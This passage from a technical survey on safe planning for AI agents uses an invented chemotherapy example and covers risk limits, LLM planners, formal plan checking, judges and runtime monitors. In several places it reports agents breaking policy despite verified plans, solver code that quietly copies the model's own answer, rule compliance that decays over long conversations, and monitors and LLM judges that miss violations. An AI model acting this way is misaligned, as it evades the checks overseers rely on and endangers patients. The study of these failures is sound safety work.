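Brant and colleagues used a more careful method, importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the policy's choices. But few patients match a policy for long. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, only one patient in 4,096 would match for all 12 steps of a 48-hour period, or two or three patients in 10,000. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, called evaluating these policies a "severe" challenge.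 An editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, described one learned fluid policy as having limited clinical use because nobody had tested it on new patients.

Adding a chance constraint would not solve the problem, because the planner would estimate the probability of harm from the same records. Lu and Yi's guarantee, for example, requires samples of every action in every state. A simulator can supply those, but a hospital could get them only by experimenting on its patients. The cautious choice is to assume the worst about untried doses, which limits the policy to doses that doctors have often given. The policy can then improve on doctors' habits, but discovering a new treatment takes a clinical trial.

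### Worst-case and probabilistic limits

A worst-case limit requires a plan to be safe in every case within stated bounds, as the schedule was for every infusion lasting one to three hours. It needs no probabilities, but it offers no protection outside the bounds. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) assumed that the other aircraft might turn, climb or descend in the least helpful way possible. They proved that from certain positions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision. The proof required a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, since no aircraft can reliably escape a more agile one.

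The pilot must also carry out the manoeuvre. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, a trade publication, only 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. A probabilistic model can include pilots who don't comply. A worst-case analysis that included them could not prove that any instruction prevents a collision, because pilots might ignore any instruction.

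Probabilistic limits allow useful work when no action is free of risk, but they are reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. If the model is wrong, a plan with a calculated risk of 0.83% could have a true risk of 3%, and nothing in the plan would show it. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) combines the two approaches for robots. Its planner considers a set of probability distributions and limits the risk of collision under the worst of them.

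A planner can also use absolute limits for some risks and limits on probability for others. The rule against gentamicin should be absolute, because another antibiotic is usually available. The limit on damage from cisplatin itself has to be a probability, because the patient cannot have the treatment without some risk. Jeannin and colleagues suggested a similar division for ACAS X, which would use its optimised table to choose only among provably safe instructions whenever there are any. One way to do this is to check each instruction just before the pilot receives it, like the filters that block unsafe actions during execution.

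### Who sets δ

People have to choose δ because it expresses how much risk is tolerable. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that people choose the cost threshold in a constrained MDP by hand and often have to tune it a lot. Tuning is harmless if it corrects a poorly chosen unit of cost, but a developer who raises the limit until the planner finds a plan is making a decision about other people's safety.

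Ono and colleagues leave the choice of risk limit to users, such as the passengers of their automated aircraft. That seems right when the users bear the risk themselves. A cancer patient may reasonably accept a 5% chance of a severe event for a good chance of a cure, but refuse it for a few extra weeks of life. The doctor has to explain what counts as severe and how reliable the estimate is. But passengers cannot accept risks on behalf of people on the ground, so a regulator has to set the limit for risks to people on the ground. For ACAS X, a team of experts from several organisations set the design targets, and the FAA has its own criteria for assessing the safety of such systems.

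A hospital also has to consider the total risk across its patients. If 1,000 patients each accept a 5% risk of a severe event, the expected number of patients who have one can be as high as 50, even when every plan stays within its limit. The hospital may therefore set a lower maximum risk per patient, or require more staff and equipment before it offers the treatment. The patient's limit and the hospital's maximum should both be fixed before planning starts. If the planner finds no plan that meets them, the patient and doctor can reconsider how much risk to accept, up to the hospital's maximum, but the agent must not raise δ itself.

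## Having a language model write the plan

The planners described so far need a formal model of the patient, the ward or the aircraft. A large language model can work from a protocol and a patient's notes in ordinary English, but the way it produces text doesn't guarantee that its plan will follow a rule. Developers therefore have the model write the plan itself, translate the problem for a classical planner, or propose plans to a separate checker until one passes.

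### Writing the plan directly

In the simplest arrangement, the developer gives the language model the available actions, the current situation, the goal and the rules, and it returns a list of actions. For the cisplatin patient, it might receive the protocol, the laboratory results and a note about the infection, and return *test, hydrate, infuse, other-antibiotic*. The developer doesn't have to write a domain model, and the language model can take into account things that a domain model would probably leave out, such as a patient living three hours from the hospital.

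Using a language model is convenient, but it gives up two guarantees. Classical planners are normally sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid according to the domain model. Many are also complete, meaning they find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a language model has neither property. It can return a plan that skips the blood test, worded as confidently as a correct one.

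A language model may also return a plan when it should report that it failed to find one. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave a model block-stacking problems and replaced more and more of the terms with meaningless names, without changing the problems themselves. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, but the model returned a plan every time. Its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words), so the scores probably understate what models can do. The lack of refusals is more worrying, because when a classical planner fails, it returns no plan and people know to get help.

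Recognising that a goal is out of reach may be a separate skill. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length, were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change. They were hardly any better at judging whether a goal was reachable, or at finding facts that every plan must make true along the way, such as the fresh blood count in the cisplatin example. The largest commercial models may not share this weakness.

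### Translating for a classical planner

A model can instead write the problem in a formal language such as PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. The planner's guarantee then applies only to the problem as the model wrote it, and models still get many rules about time wrong.

Giving the model less to translate helps. Balyo and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when their prompts included long problem files, so they gave the models only a list of objects. The initial state could come directly from the video game they were testing. In a hospital, a program could likewise copy blood counts from the laboratory record into the planner's input.

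Translating in stages can also help. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) concerns chains of chemical reactions that lead to a given molecule. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 solved every problem when they worked through structured intermediate steps, but all the models failed when they had to go directly from a chemical notation to PDDL. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on some of the intermediate steps but never produced a working plan.

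A less obvious failure occurs when the model solves the problem itself instead of only translating it for the solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three models to write programs for scheduling, logic and block-stacking problems. In 85% of them, the model began solving the problem in its written reasoning, although its instructions were to leave that to the program. Most of the programs still solved the problem from scratch, but 9% of those that ran included some or all of the model's answer. In the cisplatin example, a model might decide on a noon infusion while reasoning and write that time into the program, which would prevent the solver from choosing a safer one.

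A program that only prints the model's own answer repeats the model's mistakes. When that answer was wrong, 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently still found a correct one, but none of the 19 that printed an answer did. Ordinary tests can't detect this flaw when the copied answer is correct, because it looks the same as a computed one. Warning the models against solving the problem themselves reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Hiding the problem's values until the program ran reduced it by 97%, with no loss of accuracy.

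### Proposing plans until one passes

In the third arrangement, which *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) named LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and a set of critics tests it. One critic might check the format, another the preconditions of each action, and another the safety constraints. If the plan fails, the model receives a list of the faults and tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

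According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), the loop's soundness comes from the critics and its completeness depends on the model. If the critics are sound, they will reject any plan that breaks a rule they test, however poor the model is. But the loop can find only plans the model can propose, so it may end without a plan even when a safe one exists. Many attempts can make up for a weak model. In one test in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with up to 50 rounds, at a cost of $2.48.

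Repeated attempts also make gaps in the critics more dangerous. Suppose that 20% of a model's proposals are safe, 2% are harmful in a way that no critic tests for, and the critics reject the remaining 78%. A single attempt produces a harmful plan 2% of the time and usually produces no plan. If the model keeps trying at the same rates until a plan passes, 2 out of every 22 accepted plans, or about 9%, are harmful. Feedback from the critics could lower that figure if the model corrects the underlying fault, or raise it if the model changes only the detail that a critic flagged.

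### How well models plan now

In 2024, many researchers held that language models could not plan, and the paper that named LLM-Modulo gave the models no responsibility for planning or checking. The evidence at the time supported this view, as models often failed a common set of tests with at most five blocks to stack and plans of at most 16 steps. Models trained specifically for reasoning have since overturned this result. Debnath and colleagues still repeat the outdated claim that leading models solve fewer than 3% of standard problems.

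Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight settings from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and the validation program VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The table compares two of the models with Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's main tracks.

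| Setting | Problem size | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 5–477 blocks | 29 | 34 | 21 |
| Serving sandwiches | 4–284 children | 23 | 44 | 38 |
| Painting floor tiles | 12–899 tiles | 21 | 25 | 10 |
| Running a lift | 1–470 passengers | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Directing rovers | 1–29 rovers | 31 | 16 | 14 |
| Pushing boxes | 1–78 boxes | 22 | 15 | 15 |
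| Collecting spanners | up to 474 spanners | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Delivering packages | 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 30 | 27 |
| Total solved, of 360 | | 234 | 245 | 205 |
| Total with meaningless names | | 234 | 231 | 152 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps. Stronger models have come out since, so models in late 2026 could probably do better.

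The models did best on problems where the same few actions repeat, such as serving sandwiches, and worst on problems involving rovers and boxes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were meaningless, a much smaller drop than in Debnath and colleagues' test. That is encouraging for hospitals, where records are full of codes and abbreviations.

These problems are simpler than treatment because any valid plan counts as a solution and there are no durations, quantities, uncertain outcomes or extra safety constraints. Even so, the best model left 115 of the 360 problems unsolved. It also needs large computer clusters, whereas a classical planner often solves a problem within seconds on one processor. When Huang and colleagues added one-sentence constraints to other planning problems, both direct planning and translation got worse.

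Seipp, who helped to run the test, has since said in an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that a language model is rarely the best choice as the planner, and that having it build parts of a planner is faster and cheaper. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift in this direction. This approach can also be safer. If a model writes the heuristic that guides a classical search, a bad heuristic wastes time, but the search still returns only plans that are valid in the domain model.

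### Instructions and enforced rules

A developer can put the rule against gentamicin in the model's instructions or in a program between the agent and the pharmacy. The instruction only makes a forbidden order less likely, while the program blocks the order regardless of the model's input or reasoning. This difference grows with the length of the plan. An agent that follows an instruction at 99% of steps, independently each time, has about a 40% chance of breaking it at least once in 50 steps.

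Compliance with rules can also decline during a conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. With Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. An agent like this might keep ordering every blood count after it had stopped following the ban on gentamicin, and anyone who checked only that the blood counts were ordered would miss the violation. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

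Instructions about manner can be even weaker. The agent in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which guided people through reflection exercises, changed its behaviour when its instructions about length and advice changed. But when told to ask gently challenging questions, it did so only 1.2% of the time. An outside program could hardly test whether a question is gently challenging, so such rules have to stay in the instructions.

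An enforced rule also has to cover every way the agent could bring about the forbidden result. If the program checks only pharmacy orders, the agent could still message a ward doctor and recommend gentamicin. The agent also needs a safe alternative when the program refuses an order.

### How errors spread through a long plan

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small mistake early in an agent's work can lead to serious actions later. Suppose a language model manages all six cycles of a patient's cisplatin treatment in one conversation. At the first visit, the patient mentions an allergy to an antibiotic. By the fourth cycle, that remark may be hundreds of pages back, or a summary may have left it out. The model then writes a plan that looks complete but doesn't account for the allergy.

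Missing data are a problem for classical planners too, because they treat any fact absent from the state as false. This is safe when a dose requires "fresh blood count" to be true, but dangerous when it requires "allergic to this antibiotic" to be false, because a patient nobody has asked looks the same as one without the allergy. The precondition should therefore be a positive fact, such as "allergies checked". A language model is less predictable, because it may ask for the missing information, leave the step open or assume a typical value.

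The model can later mistake its own assumption for a fact. If no kidney test has arrived and the model writes "kidney function normal" in its notes, it may read this in the next cycle as a test result. A plan checker that takes the patient's condition from the same notes will accept a dose based on that assumption. Both the agent and the checker therefore have to take such facts from dated records outside the conversation.

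### The Perseverance drives

In December 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, which also schedules its own work with the Onboard Planner. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) confirms that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives further details.

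Signals take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover from Earth in real time. Human drivers normally study the terrain and mark a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, a system called AutoNav steers the rover around obstacles, but it cannot see far ahead. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

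The engineers gave Claude orbital images, slope data, and information from their years of driving the rover. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a path. It then criticised and revised its own waypoints and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format made for Mars rovers.

The engineers ran the commands through a rover simulation that checked over 500,000 variables, including the rover's expected positions, for hazards along the route. They also reviewed the plans themselves and made minor changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

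NASA describes the route on its page as made without input from human route planners. That fits Claude's draft, but the rover drove a version that human drivers had corrected. The process resembled the loop of proposals and critics, with a simulator and people as the critics. Claude could not have made this correction by criticizing its own work, because it did not have the ground images. Similarly, a doctor who reviews a treatment plan may know something about the patient that the model was not given.

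The engineers estimate that the method will halve the time they spend planning routes. Two successful drives are too few to show how often such routes would fail, and they do not show how much of the success was due to Claude rather than to the checks and AutoNav. The conditions were also favorable, because no people were nearby and the engineers could examine the whole plan before the rover moved.

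### Planning care over several visits

AMIE is the Google research system whose treatments followed guidelines more closely than doctors' did. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* describes how it plans care over several visits using two agents, both built on Gemini models. One talks with the patient, and the other writes the management plan, which covers tests, treatments and follow-up. The planning agent searches 627 clinical guidelines and reads about six of them in full. It then drafts four plans and merges them into one, all within about a minute.

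AMIE carries a summary of the patient, the possible diagnoses and the current plan from one visit to the next, so it does not have to rely only on the earlier conversation. Its developers note that prompting cannot guarantee a plan's structure, so they use software that restricts the model's output to a fixed format with a place for citations. This ensures that the plan has the required parts, but the model still chooses the treatment.

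The trial compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases from five specialties, including cardiology and neurology. Each case had three visits by text chat, usually about two days apart, with new symptoms or test results at the later visits. An actor played the same patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. AMIE and the doctors could consult the same guidelines. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written them.

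| Share of cases with a favourable rating | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall, visit 1 | 88% | 74% |
| Treatments appropriate, visit 2 | 85% | 71% |
| Treatments precise enough, visit 1 | 94% | 67% |
| Treatments precise enough, visit 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Treatments precise enough, visit 3 | 91% | 70% |
| No inappropriate tests, visit 3 | 83% | 86% |

All the differences in the table except the last were statistically significant. At the two follow-up visits, AMIE and the doctors did not differ significantly on whether the plan was appropriate overall. The trial supports the claim that AMIE's plans were at least as good as the doctors' in these conditions. But doctors don't usually work by text chat, the cases came from the guidelines, and no real patient followed the plans. The specialists also did not consider 12% of AMIE's first plans appropriate. In a separate test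 on medicines, AMIE answered only 73.8% of the easier questions correctly even when it could look up drug information, while doctors with the same kind of help scored 67.4%.

Later studies of AMIE add little evidence about its plans. In a pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE scored 62.5% and doctors 67.5% for treatment and management in video consultations. The scoring was automatic, and the margin of error was much larger than the gap. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) involved real patients, but AMIE only interviewed them before they saw a doctor. In 57% of cases, the doctors thought the interview had definitely or probably changed what they did.

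Other medical agents have also advised more than they have planned. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies published up to June 2025 and found no treatment planning or prescribing in about 59% of them. In a November 2026 review, Ardic found that the evidence on clinical agents still came mainly from technical tests, prototypes and conceptual work, with relatively few prospective studies in routine care.

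## Checking a finished plan before it runs

Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, because a planner may have to search billions of states, while a checker only has to follow one plan to its end. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) describes a program that uses a validator to score candidate plans for emergency teams, because validating a plan often takes much less computation than generating one. A checker can also be simple enough for people to inspect, and it can check any plan, whether a search program, a language model or a doctor wrote it.

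Checking methods differ mainly in how many of a plan's possible runs they cover.

| Method | Input | Meaning of a pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step validation | Domain model, initial state, goal and one sequence of actions | The sequence works if every action has its expected effect | Writing the domain model |
| Simulation | A program that imitates the patient or machine, and a range of conditions | No violation occurred in the runs tried | A realistic simulator and many runs |
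| Model checking | The plan with all its branches, a finite model of what may happen, and formulas | No run of the model breaks a formula | Computing time, which grows quickly when things happen in parallel |
| Theorem proving | The plan as a program, a property and some assumptions | The property follows from the assumptions, whatever the values | Expert time |

### Validating one sequence

VAL, the validator that most planning competitions use, takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan. As Huang and colleagues describe it, VAL tests whether each action's preconditions are true when the action is due to happen, and then whether the final state satisfies the goal. It would reject the plan *test, infuse, hydrate* at the second step, because the patient is not yet hydrated. But it would accept *test, hydrate, infuse, gentamicin* if the files contained no rule about the kidneys.

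VAL may itself have bugs. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) uses a proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, to define exactly what makes a plan with durations valid and to prove that its own validator follows that definition. The validator was practical to use in the paper's tests.

A checker can test a rule about order by running the plan through an automaton like the one that Zaman and Neary's compiler builds into the actions. For the blood-count formula, the table below uses the names *unchecked* for "dose forbidden", *checked* for "dose allowed" and *violated* for "rule broken".

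| Current state | After a count | After a dose | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Checked | Violated | Unchecked |
| Checked | Checked | Unchecked | Checked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton starts in *unchecked*. In the plan *count, dose, dose*, the count moves it to *checked* and the first dose moves it back to *unchecked*. The third step is a dose without a new count, so the automaton moves to *violated* and stays there. The checker can report the step that broke the rule, and the planner can repair the plan by inserting a count before the second dose. The new plan, *count, dose, count, dose*, ends in *unchecked*, which is acceptable because no dose follows. Deleting the second dose would also satisfy the formula, but the patient would miss a treatment. The checker therefore also has to test a repaired plan against the goal and the other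 constraints.

Validation works less well when a step depends on a result that isn't known until the plan runs. Nobody knows before treatment starts whether the second count will be high enough, so a validator has to assume a result and check the plan for that case only.

### Simulating many conditions

A simulator can run the plan thousands of times with slow infusions, low counts and late nurses. It can also include details that are hard to express in logic, such as the level of a drug in the blood from minute to minute.

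If *n* independent runs show no violation, the true violation rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So a thousand clean runs are still compatible with harm to almost three patients in a thousand. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a thousand. Testers can look for rare faults by choosing extreme conditions, but then the 3/*n* estimate no longer applies. The estimate also describes only simulated patients, who may differ from real ones.

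### Checking every branch

Suppose a plan starts with a blood count and a dose. If the patient then develops an infection, the agent treats it and gives the next dose. Otherwise, it takes a new count before giving the next dose. A validator that follows only the usual case finds nothing wrong, but in the infection branch the agent gives the second dose without a new count. A model checker examines both branches and returns the faulty run as a counterexample.

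With one yes-or-no result per cycle, a plan has 64 possible runs over six cycles and more than a million over 20. A model checker avoids checking each run separately by pairing each position in the plan with each state of the rule's automaton and visiting every reachable pair once. The automaton for the blood-count rule has three states, so a plan with 20 positions has at most 60 pairs, regardless of the number of runs. Parallel activities are harder to check because their positions multiply, so three patients with 20 positions each have 8,000 joint positions.

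Lim and colleagues used this method in their April 2026 study of robots that carry printed parts to a shared assembly station. GPT-5 wrote a task plan from requirements in plain English, and a program turned the plan into an automaton covering every order in which the robots might start and finish their tasks. The checker then searched for a run that broke a safety rule. Some rules fixed an order, such as moving a pin before a gear, and others kept two events from happening at once. If the checker found a violation, GPT-5 received the faulty plan, the broken rule and the run that broke it, and could try up to five times to repair the plan. The researchers ran 20 trials of each scenario.

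| Robots, parts and rules | Rules kept by GPT-5 alone | Rules kept with checking and repair | Average repair attempts | States explored | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 170 | 0.10 s |
| 3, 4 and 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1,378 | 1.53 s |
| 4, 6 and 4 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 14,618 | 25.46 s |

The results fall short of 100% because GPT-5 sometimes failed to repair its plan, not because the checker missed a violation. In the largest scenario, 11 of the 80 rule tests (four rules in 20 trials) still failed at the end. A factory that ran only plans that passed every test would have had no plan to run in between 3 and 11 of the 20 trials. One baseline figure, 75.93%, is not a possible score for three rules in 20 trials, although it would fit 18 trials.

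Checking also became much slower as the scenarios grew. Adding one robot, two parts and one rule made the search about ten times as large. A ward has more patients than this factory had robots, so a hospital would probably have to check small groups of patients separately.

### Proving a property

A model checker of this kind needs a finite model, so it has to divide time and measurements into steps. A proof can cover infinitely many schedules without doing this. Suppose a plan gives gentamicin *w* hours after the infusion ends, where *w* is at least 24. Then G = E + *w*, so G − E = *w* ≥ 24 no matter when the infusion ends.

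Programs can now find many such proofs without help. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, had language models write plans in a small programming language and used a verifier called Dafny to prove three things about each plan before it ran:

- Every action's preconditions are true whenever the plan reaches it.
- The plan can't get stuck.
- Every possible run follows the policy rules.

In the cisplatin example, the verifier would use the condition on a branch, "the count is at or above the limit", to prove that a dose on that branch is permitted. It would also reject a plan that gives a dose when the count is above the limit and postpones it when the count is below, because the plan has no branch for a count exactly at the limit. The example in He and colleagues' paper is a plan for cancelling an airline booking. It checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but not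 whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, so the verifier rejects it.

Writing and checking the formulas took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The language model could retry up to eight times to produce a plan that passed. When it could assemble plans from smaller ones that Dafny had already verified, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write each plan whole.

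But proving the plans prevented few violations. In 50 airline tasks, agents based on GPT-5.4-mini broke the policy 13 times with unchecked plans, 10 times with checking, and 12 times with checking and ready-made smaller plans. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 27, 24 and 22. Some plans went ahead with only partial proofs, and the agents did not always follow their plans. The violations stopped only when a monitor also blocked forbidden actions as the agents worked.

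### Checking medical protocols

Protocure, a European research project, applied these methods to treatment protocols. The main account is *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006). The researchers chose two well-regarded protocols, an American one for jaundice in newborns and a Dutch one for type 2 diabetes. They rewrote both in Asbru and then translated them for KIV, a theorem prover that a person guides. The ten-page jaundice protocol became about 40 plans.

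The researchers found 17 problems in the jaundice protocol and 44 in the diabetes protocol while rewriting them, before trying to prove anything. Of these 61 problems, 48 were gaps. For instance, doctors were supposed to consider a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, but the jaundice protocol did not define "rapid". That protocol also contradicted itself. It covered only healthy newborns and classed babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours as not healthy, yet it gave advice for those babies.

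ten Teije and colleagues describe two attempts at proof in detail. The first concerned intensive phototherapy, which uses light to lower bilirubin. According to the model, the level should fall by at least 1 mg/dl within four to six hours. KIV proved this automatically in more than a thousand steps, after the researchers had corrected errors in their formula. The proof does not show that light lowers bilirubin. In the model, the treatment stops if the level fails to fall, so the property is true for as long as the treatment continues.

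The second property, taken from an outside quality standard, was that a baby has at most one more bilirubin test after phototherapy ends. The protocol did not guarantee this, because a baby observed for more than 24 hours could have two tests. The researchers proved the property after assuming that observation lasted less than 24 hours and that bilirubin was normal when phototherapy ended and stayed normal. Medical experts agreed that these assumptions cover most newborns.

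Three experts judged most of the errors in the jaundice protocol clinically minor, but about half of those in the diabetes protocol very serious, including one that was extremely serious. Protocure's *Project objectives* describes this work as a one-year pilot. The work took more than a person-year and needed specialists in medicine, Asbru and formal proof.

The next phase of the project used model checking, which needs less guidance. In *Verification of Medical Guidelines by Model Checking* (2006), Bäumler, Balser and colleagues checked about 400 properties of the jaundice protocol in three and a half hours. About 360 were general, such as "every plan eventually ends", and 40 were medical. The model allowed the baby's measurements to change in any way, so a pass did not depend on how a typical baby responds. To keep the model finite, the researchers replaced every condition about time with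 a random yes or no. This simplification cannot hide a violation of a rule that must hold in every run, but it can cause false alarms, so someone has to examine each counterexample.

Bäumler and colleagues do not say how many properties held, but they found many cases that the protocol's modellers had forgotten. In one, bilirubin did not fall during intensive phototherapy and the treatment continued anyway. This contradicts the property proved with KIV, though each result can be correct for its own model. The results probably differ because the treatment in the KIV program stops whenever bilirubin leaves the range for intensive phototherapy, while in the later model it can continue if ordinary phototherapy has already failed.

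Model checking can also compare two documents. Hommersom, Groot and Lucas, in *Checking Guideline Conformance of Medical Protocols Using Modular Model Checking*, wrote the Dutch national guideline on breast cancer as 12 formulas, to test a protocol based on it. They also checked the protocol against seven courses of treatment from a surgical textbook, and found that it allowed six. The seventh was for patients whose tested lymph nodes had no cancer, but whose surgeon could not remove the whole tumour without removing the breast. The textbook recommended removing only the breast, while the protocol recommended removing the lymph nodes in the armpit too. The national guideline agreed with the protocol, so the textbook may have been at fault, though only doctors could decide that.

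*Using model checking for critiquing based on clinical guidelines* (Groot, Hommersom and colleagues, 2009) compares a guideline with the treatment that individual patients received. Given a patient's test results, an action is required if it happens in every run that the guideline allows, forbidden if it happens in none, and otherwise optional. A plan checker could apply the same rule when a doctor changes a plan.

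### A second language model as the judge

Developers can avoid formal notation by asking another language model whether a plan is acceptable. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on plans from a standard benchmark. GPT-5 and GPT-4o either judged directly whether each plan was valid or translated it for NuSMV, a model checker.

| Method | Plans left undecided | Correct, among those decided | Invalid plans, among those accepted |
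|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0% | 99.59% | 0.35% |
| GPT-5 as translator | 6.87% | 95.89% | 0.56% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0% | 80.37% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4o as translator | 34.61% | 52.06% | 40.81% |

Direct judgement did better than translation with both models. If undecided plans count as failures, translation with GPT-5 was right about only 89% of all plans. The translation was the weak point, because NuSMV can check only the version it receives. Barring bugs, a validator with a correct domain file would get every plan in this test right. The test is therefore a reason not to let a language model write the formal version unchecked, but it is little evidence against checkers whose domain model people have reviewed.

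Judges do much worse when agents have to follow detailed policies over many steps. A study by He and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails, a system in which a language model judges each action before the agent takes it. Across three sets of tasks and four models, agents broke the rules 305 times without a safeguard and 249 times with the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, there were 11 violations both with and without the judge. Two existing monitors that use explicit rules instead of a judge did only a little better, with 212 and 223 violations.

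The system built by He and colleagues had no violations, but they counted violations with the same formulas the system enforces, so a score of zero was almost certain. They also corrected and added formulas while reviewing the results. A better test would have used rules written by someone else.

A language model judge still has one advantage over a formal checker, which is that it may flag gentamicin even if nobody has written a rule against it, because it was trained on text about drug interactions. A hospital could use both, letting the formal checker reject plans and having a pharmacist review anything the judge flags, but the judge's approval should not override a failed check.

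### Mistakes that pass every check

A proof covers only the domain model and the listed constraints. If the domain model records gentamicin as harmless to the kidneys, the plan to give it on the evening of a cisplatin dose passes all four kinds of check. A simulator built from the same drug data would show healthy kidneys afterwards. An unsafe plan can also pass because nobody listed the hazard. The Alloy analysis of the calendar agent, for example, looked only for leaks that somebody had described. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* warns that planning files may leave out constraints that people take for granted.

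If the checker shares a domain model with a sound planner, every plan from that planner will pass unless the software has a bug, so the checker needs its own source of facts. A hospital could have a team write the planner's domain model but take the checker's list of drug interactions from the pharmacy's database. A disagreement between the two would reveal a mistake in one of them. The hospital should also give the checker some plans known to be dangerous, because a checker that accepts them is missing a rule or a fact.

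A pass can also go out of date. It applies to the patient's condition at the time of the check, so the plan needs to be checked again if a ward doctor writes a new prescription.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues systematically reviewed 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, of ways to specify, check and enforce safe plans for language-model agents. They used GRADE, a scale from medicine, to rate the evidence for nine main claims, and rated it moderate for two and very low for seven. A very low rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These ratings are generous, because they started each claim at the top of the scale, while GRADE's guidelines would start observational studies at "low".

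Two claims have moderate support: none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and language models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time. Neither shows that checking plans prevents harm. The claim closest to plan checking is that a program can find structural faults in an agent's workflow in under a second. It rests on a single study of 18 workflows, of which 27% had structural faults and 55% broke a rule about human approval.

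The review has weaknesses. One person did the original screening, and a second search in September 2026 found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed. The review still presents the 2024 figures for translation into PDDL as a main finding, although newer models do far better. It also leaves out Protocure, which predates language-model agents.

Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Each cycle of cisplatin involves a blood count, hydration and an infusion, so six cycles for one patient take 18 actions, and a plan for ten such patients would have 180.

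## Monitoring the plan and responding to hazards

A plan checker checks a plan against a description of the patient, but once treatment starts, events may differ from that description. The infusion may run slowly, a blood count may be lower than expected, or a ward doctor may prescribe something the agent has no record of. The agent may also depart from its own plan, as some agents did in He and colleagues' tests. A runtime monitor checks for these differences while there is still time to act.

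A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind the earlier safety check still hold. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes robots whose developers verify the software before use and then have a monitor test whether the conditions they assumed still hold during operation. The cisplatin schedule, for example, was safe for every infusion lasting one to three hours. If the pump is still running after three hours, that guarantee no longer applies, and the agent has to recheck the later steps even though nothing has gone wrong with the patient.

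### The monitoring loop

The monitor compares its observations of the patient or machine with the plan's predictions. It classifies any difference by how much harm it could cause and how soon, then chooses a response. The table gives an example of each response. As before, the numbers are invented and the example is not medical advice.

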